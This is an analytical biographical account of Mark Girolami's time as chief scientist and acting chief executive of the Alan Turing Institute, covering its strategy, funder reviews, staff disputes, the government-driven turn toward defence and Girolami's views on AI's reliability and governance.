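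The figures partly support Innes. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a London company, told the same hearing that GPT-4 had cost something like $100 million to develop. The institute's core grant was £15 million a year, so no chief scientist could have built a rival with it. But Brooks also said that his company had adapted Meta's open model Llama 2 within days and for a time had the best open language model in the world, so useful work was possible on a much smaller budget. A lack of money also doesn't explain a failure to see the technology coming, especially as Innes said that the models had been "current in the research community for some time". Two years later, UnHerd (2025) was still calling the institute slow to recognise their importance.

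### Four directors and a staff letter

In February 2024 the institute appointed four directors of science and innovation to carry out the strategy:

- Marc Deisenroth, of University College London, for environment and sustainability
- Aldo Faisal, of Imperial College London, for health
- Tim Watson, of Loughborough University, who had run the institute's defence programme since 2022, for defence and national security
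- Andrew Duncan, of Imperial, a former group leader in Girolami's data-centric engineering programme, for fundamental research

Jon Crowcroft and Mike Wooldridge became special advisers. Girolami told UKTN (2024) that the challenges would require "a remarkable effort" but he was confident of meaningful progress. Nearly a year after Turing 2.0 launched, the directors' first task was still to decide on the "missions" within each challenge.

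All four directors were men. Personnel Today reported that more than 180 people signed a letter about this to Innes, Girolami and the chief operating officer, Jonathan Atkins. The signatories said they did not mean to belittle the new directors' achievements, but asked what the leadership had done to attract applicants from under-represented groups and how many women had been shortlisted. The leadership group the letter referred to had 13 men and six women, while 47% of the institute's staff were women.

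Innes replied that appointments were made "through free and fair competition and on the basis of merit", and welcomed further discussion of how to make the leadership more diverse. The published reply did not include shortlist figures, which would have been the most useful evidence. If four posts were filled at random from a pool that was 53% male, like the institute's staff, all four would go to men about 8% of the time (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.08), and more often if the pool had more men. The outcome alone is therefore not enough to judge whether the process was fair. Girolami does not appear to have replied in public, although he had made diversity part of his programme in 2021.

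### The funder's review

In April 2024 EPSRC, the institute's main public funder, published a more thorough assessment, the *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute*. A panel of outside experts led by Nick Jennings had interviewed staff, partners and critics during 2023. The panel found strong evidence of high-quality research, and its examples included work in Girolami's own field, digital twins, on energy grids and farms. It also backed the three grand challenges.

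The panel was much less satisfied with the plans for carrying them out. The institute had not explained how it would achieve the strategy, what results it expected or which existing projects it would stop. The panel also doubted that staff understood the strategy as clearly as the chief executive and the chair did. Some outsiders told the panel that the institute duplicated university research and competed with universities for grants. The panel advised the institute to use its ethics researchers' insights in its other research programmes. Before the four directors were appointed, it had also noted that the diversity visible among staff was less evident in senior posts.

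Some of this fell within Girolami's remit, since he was responsible for ethics and for both writing and delivering the strategy. Other obstacles were beyond his control. Under the founding agreement, every board member could veto decisions, and the founding universities kept that power after they stopped contributing core funds. EPSRC had also been renewing the core grant one year at a time, which made long programmes risky. In 2024, Times Higher Education published an article headlined *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’*.

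The panel recommended further funding on four conditions: a new governance structure, a clearer strategy, a plan for implementing it and a five-year financial plan. Innes replied that the institute had already rewritten its constitution and was working on the rest. According to the Alan Turing Institute (2024), EPSRC awarded £100 million over five years. That is £20 million a year, a third more than before. The even balance between the three challenges did not last. UKTN (2025) reported that in mid-2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the institute to put defence and national security at its core.

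### Views on AI and its risks

In November 2021, Girolami told the IET, a professional body for engineers, that AI was an "umbrella term" for technologies built from data, computing and algorithms. He left "solving intelligence" to others. In the full interview, *‘Sitting on data is like sitting on an oilfield’*, he argued that algorithms which had "plodded along" 30 years earlier now performed at almost superhuman levels because they had far more data and computing power. His argument explains much of the improvement but understates the role of the algorithms. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's AI taskforce, told the Lords that language models had succeeded partly because the transformer, introduced in 2017, uses computing power so effectively.

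Girolami told Xandra in March 2023 that "the machines that we work with don't think". He said systems like ChatGPT were big statistical models that learn the regularities of language. But in the same month the institute's strategy described AI as "machines that think", with the phrase in quotation marks.

His description of the models is accurate, but to show that they don't think, he would also have to show that no statistical model could. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, started from the same facts when he spoke to the Lords and concluded that a language model is "a simulation of the human mind". By late 2026 AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Someone could still deny that these systems think, for instance if thinking requires consciousness, but we can no longer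 infer much from that about what they can do.

Girolami's remarks about failure have held up better. Policymakers and governments were about to rely on AI tools, but he told Xandra that scientists like himself who develop them are "not entirely clear as to how they work" and so do not know how they might fail. A small change in operating conditions could turn sensible output into something "wildly weird" and possibly dangerous.

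This worry comes from statistics. If an engineer fits a flexible curve to measurements taken between 0 and 10 °C, the curve may pass through every point and still give an absurd value at 12 °C, because no data constrained it there. A language model has billions of adjustable numbers instead of a handful, and its users cannot easily tell when a request has taken it outside the range of its training. Girolami's concern about bias has a similar origin. The training text is a huge sample of the internet that nobody designed to be representative, so nobody knows exactly how it is skewed. The statistical finite element method is an attempt to deal with the same kind of problem in structures by attaching a reliable margin of error to each prediction. Large language models still lack an equally dependable measure of error, and in late 2026 the methods for aligning and monitoring them remain imperfect.

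He compared AI to aviation. People flew before they fully understood flight, and flying became safe partly through lessons from terrible crashes. He argued that AI developers should not have to learn that way and should reduce the risks when they design and deploy their systems. The comparison is persuasive as a warning but less helpful as a method. The aviation industry learned from its disasters because a crash is obvious and investigators can usually find the cause. A biased or subtly wrong answer from an AI system may go unnoticed, so developers have to look for failures deliberately.

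Girolami wanted more research on robustness, to keep a safe system from "flipping" to an unsafe one, and on bias. He also wanted people kept in the loop, and credited ChatGPT's quality to the human feedback in its training. Such feedback works best when people can judge the output, and it has become harder to give as AI systems take on longer tasks and produce work that few people can check.

Girolami made his most emphatic statement on governance in November 2021, when he told Marr that "the technology is the easy part". He said the hard part was the legal, ethical and political side, and that every undergraduate should take a course in it. This fits his argument about the Amsterdam footbridge, that engineers should settle ethical questions alongside technical ones. But his claim that the technology is easy is difficult to reconcile with what he said 16 months later. If a system's builders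 do not know how it might fail, the technology is not easy, and regulators cannot set sensible limits for it until someone finds out.

### Science, schools and research policy

Girolami's main example of AI's benefits was AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting how proteins fold. He told Xandra that it combined large amounts of data with clever engineering and gave biologists a new tool for studying the origins of disease. He expected AI to "supercharge" scientific discovery. He was more guarded about its effect on creativity, and thought it sensible to wait and see, because personal computers, the internet and the iPhone had all led to uses that nobody foresaw. His prediction about science has held up and was, if anything, too modest. He pictured scientists using AI as a tool, but AI systems have since produced important mathematical proofs themselves.

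He was not worried about education. Calculators had made mental arithmetic less important and freed schools to teach other mathematics, and he thought language models would do something similar. His example was a former doctoral student, now a professor, who had ChatGPT write the routine parts of a grant application and spent the time saved on the argument for the research. The example only partly supports his view, because the professor already knew how to write the routine parts, unlike a pupil who has never learned to.

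Girolami gave his policy views in an undated interview with the New Statesman while he was chief scientist. He praised the new Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds risky research, and said that British science needed long-term money with less bureaucracy. EPSRC's panel later said much the same about the institute's own one-year grants. He wanted the government to recommit to spending 2.4% of GDP on research and development, and preferably more, because some competitors would be at 3% by the time Britain got there. He admired Singapore's intellectual property rules and its "regulatory sandboxes", which let companies try out products under supervision. Asked for one law he would pass, he said he would make computer science compulsory up to and including GCSE, the exams that pupils in England usually take at 16.

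One would expect these views from the head of science at a publicly funded institute, and they draw little on statistics. He explained each in a sentence or two, without estimating what more research spending would achieve or saying what schools should drop to make room for computer science.

### Extinction risk

Girolami seems to have said nothing in public about the largest claims about AI's dangers. He appears not to have commented on the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, or on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which declared that May that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Nor does he seem to have discussed alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend. His warnings concern tools that malfunction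 in unfamiliar conditions, rather than capable systems that work well towards the wrong goal.

Girolami's colleagues disagreed about the May statement, and neither position can be taken as his. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Edinburgh and the Turing, signed it, while The Herald listed Mhairi Aitken, an ethics fellow at the institute, among the academics who thought it unhelpful.

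## Acting chief executive and after, 2025 to 2026

In July 2025, little more than a year after the institute's five-year grant, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to Doug Gurr, the chair of its board. Kyle demanded that the institute concentrate on defence, security and intelligence, and on "sovereign" AI, meaning AI that Britain can control. The institute had already begun to reorganise, but according to The Stack, Kyle thought that "further action was needed" for it to reach its full potential. Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025) reported employees' allegations that Kyle had threatened to withdraw the institute's funding if it did not do more defence research.

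Kyle accepted that the institute was independent, but argued that it owed citizens value for money and that Britain needed stronger AI for national security. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, went further that month and called for the institute to be "dismantled and rebuilt from the ground up", according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank* (2025).

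The government had good reason to say that the institute lacked focus. EPSRC's panel had complained in 2024 that the institute would not say which projects it planned to stop. But a lack of focus only justified dropping some subjects, and the same panel had backed all three of the grand challenges that Girolami helped to choose. The minister whose department supplied most of the institute's money made a political choice to put defence first.

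Innes and Gurr agreed on 15 August to "step up" work on defence, national security and sovereign capabilities. Some academics outside the institute objected. Harin Sellahewa, professor of computing at the University of Buckingham, doubted the institute would make a lasting impact on the world's most pressing problems if it limited itself to defence and a few projects in environment and healthcare. Sellahewa also warned, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that the Alan Turing Institute CEO*, that the shift might exclude many researchers from the institute's work.

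### The staff complaint and Innes's resignation

By August, staff had taken their concerns to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They alleged financial mismanagement, a toxic workplace culture and a failure to deliver the institute's mission, as Horton reported in *New Turing Programme Aims to Harness AI for National Priorities* (2025). The government also held that the institute was failing at its job, but the minister wanted it to work on a new subject, while the staff wanted new leaders.

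The institute replied that an earlier whistleblowing complaint to UKRI had led to an independent investigation that found no concerns, according to Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute*. In September, Lord Vallance, a minister, told Parliament that UKRI had not investigated the complaint itself, but had passed it to the institute's own whistleblowing team and later received the response to an independent review (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). An outsider therefore examined the allegations, but the institute was responsible for handling a complaint about its own conduct, which gives weaker reassurance than a finding by the funder or the regulator.

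Innes announced her resignation on 4 September 2025, saying it was the "right time for new leadership", and planned to stay until later in the year. The Guardian's *Head of UK’s beleaguered Alan Turing Institute resigns* (2025) attributed her departure to a staff revolt and the government's demands. Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025) reported that the Charity Commission had by then opened a regulatory compliance case. Such a case is a step short of a statutory inquiry and does not imply wrongdoing. Kyle left the technology department in a reshuffle the same month, but the institute continued in the direction he had set.

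Employees called for a total change in leadership, according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025). Taken literally, that would have included Girolami, who had been chief scientist for almost four years and had been responsible for the strategy. It is unclear whether the staff meant him, and he does not appear to have responded publicly.

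Gurr told the BBC in October that every concern had been independently investigated and that there was "no substance" to the accusations. The commission's case was still open then. When the commission later closed the case, it gave the trustees advice and guidance on governance. This outcome came nowhere near confirming the worst allegations, but the regulator evidently thought the trustees could have done better, which is hard to reconcile with Gurr's blanket denial.

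### The programme of October 2025

On 28 October 2025 the institute launched a new science and innovation programme. It organised the work into "missions", projects with a practical goal:

- tools to protect energy, transport and other critical infrastructure from cyberattacks
- faster and more accurate forecasts of weather, oceans and sea ice
- lower emissions from transport, manufacturing and infrastructure
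- digital twins of individual patients' hearts, to improve the treatment of critically ill people

Girolami presented the programme as chief scientist, saying it was "designed to play to the UK's strengths" and would make society more secure, healthy and resilient. He said the institute's purpose was to get public servants and critical industries to adopt AI and data science, so that they would make better decisions and the economy would grow. In 2021 he had sought "global grand challenges", but by 2025 he was describing a national service whose success would depend on whether British organisations used its work.

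The forecasting mission had the most concrete evidence behind it. Conventional weather models solve the equations of the atmosphere step by step on a fine grid, which takes a supercomputer. A machine-learning model learns from past records how one state of the weather leads to the next, and can then produce a forecast with little computation. The institute said that its recent forecasts ran tens of times faster than traditional systems and used thousands of times less computing power. Such comparisons usually leave out the computing needed to train the model, and they do not measure how accurate the forecasts are.

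The heart mission was closest to Girolami's own research. Doctors cannot directly measure the stiffness of a living patient's heart muscle, so a digital twin has to infer it from scans and other readings, much as his team inferred the behaviour of a railway bridge from strain sensors. The institute planned to build on what it described as the first trial of digital twins at scale in the National Health Service.

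Defence received the clearest increase in attention. The institute already had research centres for defence AI, cyber defence and security policy, and it promised to work more closely with the armed forces and intelligence community on AI security, sensing and the assessment of strategic threats. National Technology News reported in *Alan Turing Institute announces new programme to defend UK against cyber-attacks* that the institute had also commissioned Blythe Crawford, a former RAF air commodore who had recently commanded the Air and Space Warfare Centre, to advise the board on how to support the government's ambitions. Crawford's recommendations were due in November.

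The institute kept all three fields of the 2023 strategy, so it had met Kyle's demand by changing the balance between them rather than by becoming a defence laboratory. The programme was also more specific than its predecessor, which made it easier to check than a promise to transform healthcare. In a few years, it will be possible to find out whether hospitals use heart twins and whether patients do better.

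The institute also answered the panel's complaint about old projects. It had closed, spun out or completed 78 projects that did not fit the new direction. The figure may overstate the cuts, because it includes projects that had run their course as well as those the institute ended early. Three directors and the chief technology officer, besides Innes, had also left in the preceding months amid the reorganisation.

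### Girolami in charge

Girolami succeeded Innes as acting chief executive. The exact date is hard to establish, but he was still speaking as chief scientist in late October 2025 and held the acting post in 2026. The arrangement was reportedly temporary, and he was to return to full duties as chief scientist afterwards. The board had chosen a senior member of the leadership that staff wanted replaced, but the practical reason was obvious, since he had been with the institute from the beginning and many other senior people had left.

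He seems to have made no major public statement in the role, and it is difficult to trace any particular decision to him. He was waiting for both a successor and a verdict from the main funder, so he had little room to change the institute's direction. His job was largely to continue the October programme, which he had helped to present.

In the spring of 2026, before the new chief executive had started, UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* reported the conclusions of an independent midterm review. The panel found strong foundations and "clear evidence of scientific excellence", but judged that the institute's strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory" and that it still had to set out a clear strategic purpose.

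The panel recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. It also wanted clearer rules for setting priorities, stronger governance, and better relations with the institute's main partners, including seats for them on the board. It asked the institute to agree with EPSRC on how to measure value for money and to reinstate external scientific advice and scrutiny.

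The word "reinstate" implies that the institute had given up a check on its science. Whoever made that decision, the lapse concerned Girolami's area as chief scientist. The finding about strategic purpose is also awkward for him, because EPSRC's panel had asked for a clearer strategy in 2024, and the funder's reviewers were still asking for one two years later, after a new programme had been introduced.

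In 2024 the funder's expert panel endorsed defence, environment and health together, but in 2026 its panel wanted one mission built around security. Neither panel found that the science in environment or health was poor. The poor mark for "alignment" partly reflects a change in the government's priorities after Girolami had written his strategy. That change does not explain the weak governance or the missing measure of value for money.

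### George Williamson and national resilience

George Williamson, who had run the government unit that builds devices for Britain's spy agencies, was expected to take over as chief executive in May 2026. UKRI wanted a plan with measures of success from the institute by September, and promised an independent assessment of it.

Williamson adopted the recommended focus. *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Guardian interview in which Williamson said that "national resilience" would be the institute's main concern, from guarding critical systems to detecting disinformation backed by foreign states. The United States had temporarily blocked foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June, and Williamson argued that Britain should have some AI it can use without anyone's permission. The institute could not match the budgets of the large AI companies, but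 it could build smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups.

The institute began recruiting for this in October with a job advertisement, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*. It sought someone to direct the training of medium-sized language models and their "distillation", in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. The salary was £96,000 to £115,000. *Turing 2.0* had given language models only a short paragraph three and a half years earlier, but the institute was now treating them as a matter of national importance. The advertisement lists environment, sustainability, defence and fundamental research as the institute's mission areas and leaves out health. Health had clearly become less prominent, although a job advertisement is not a strategy and does not prove that the heart mission has ended.

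Williamson, the new chief executive, also doubted claims that AI could wipe out humanity, and had seen no convincing evidence for the percentages some people in the industry quote for that risk. Girolami had not addressed the subject.

By the end of November the institute's standing had improved. A midterm review found "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026). This may be the follow-up assessment that UKRI had promised. The verdict alone does not show how much of the progress began under Girolami and how much came with Williamson.

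### Girolami's present position

Girolami spoke about digital twins at London Tech Week on 10 June 2026. The conference's speaker page gave him a new title, "Executive Adviser to the CEO & Chief Scientist". He may have been chief scientist as well as an adviser to the chief executive, or he may have been advising both the chief executive and a separate chief scientist.

The second reading looks more likely, because London Tech Week's *Jason McEwen* and SXSW London's *Jason McEwen* both describe McEwen, a professor at University College London, as the institute's interim chief scientist. McEwen also directed its fundamental research, a role Andrew Duncan had been given in 2024. But since McEwen's title was interim, he may have filled in only while Girolami was running the institute, and the profiles may not have been updated after Girolami returned as chief scientist.

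Meanwhile, the institute advertised until 2 August for a permanent Chief Scientific Officer to define its scientific direction, shape its research and sit on its executive team. The job is much the same as the one Girolami took on in 2021, but the listed duties no longer mention ethics and now include convening a scientific advisory board, which fits the review's call for outside scrutiny. Candidates also had to be eligible for Developed Vetting, the security clearance for people with regular access to top-secret material. This requirement gives some support to Sellahewa's worry that the new focus would shut out some researchers.

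The institute also sought a new chair of trustees in July and a chief technology officer in September. A year after staff demanded a total change of leadership, a nearly complete one was under way, though the institute did not present it as a response to their demand.

The name of the new Chief Scientific Officer does not appear to be public, and Girolami's title in December 2026 is uncertain. An undated University of Cambridge biography still lists him as chief scientist, but it may be out of date. There is no sign of an announcement that he has left the institute. The advertisement is not evidence that he has, since an executive adviser could work alongside a new Chief Scientific Officer.
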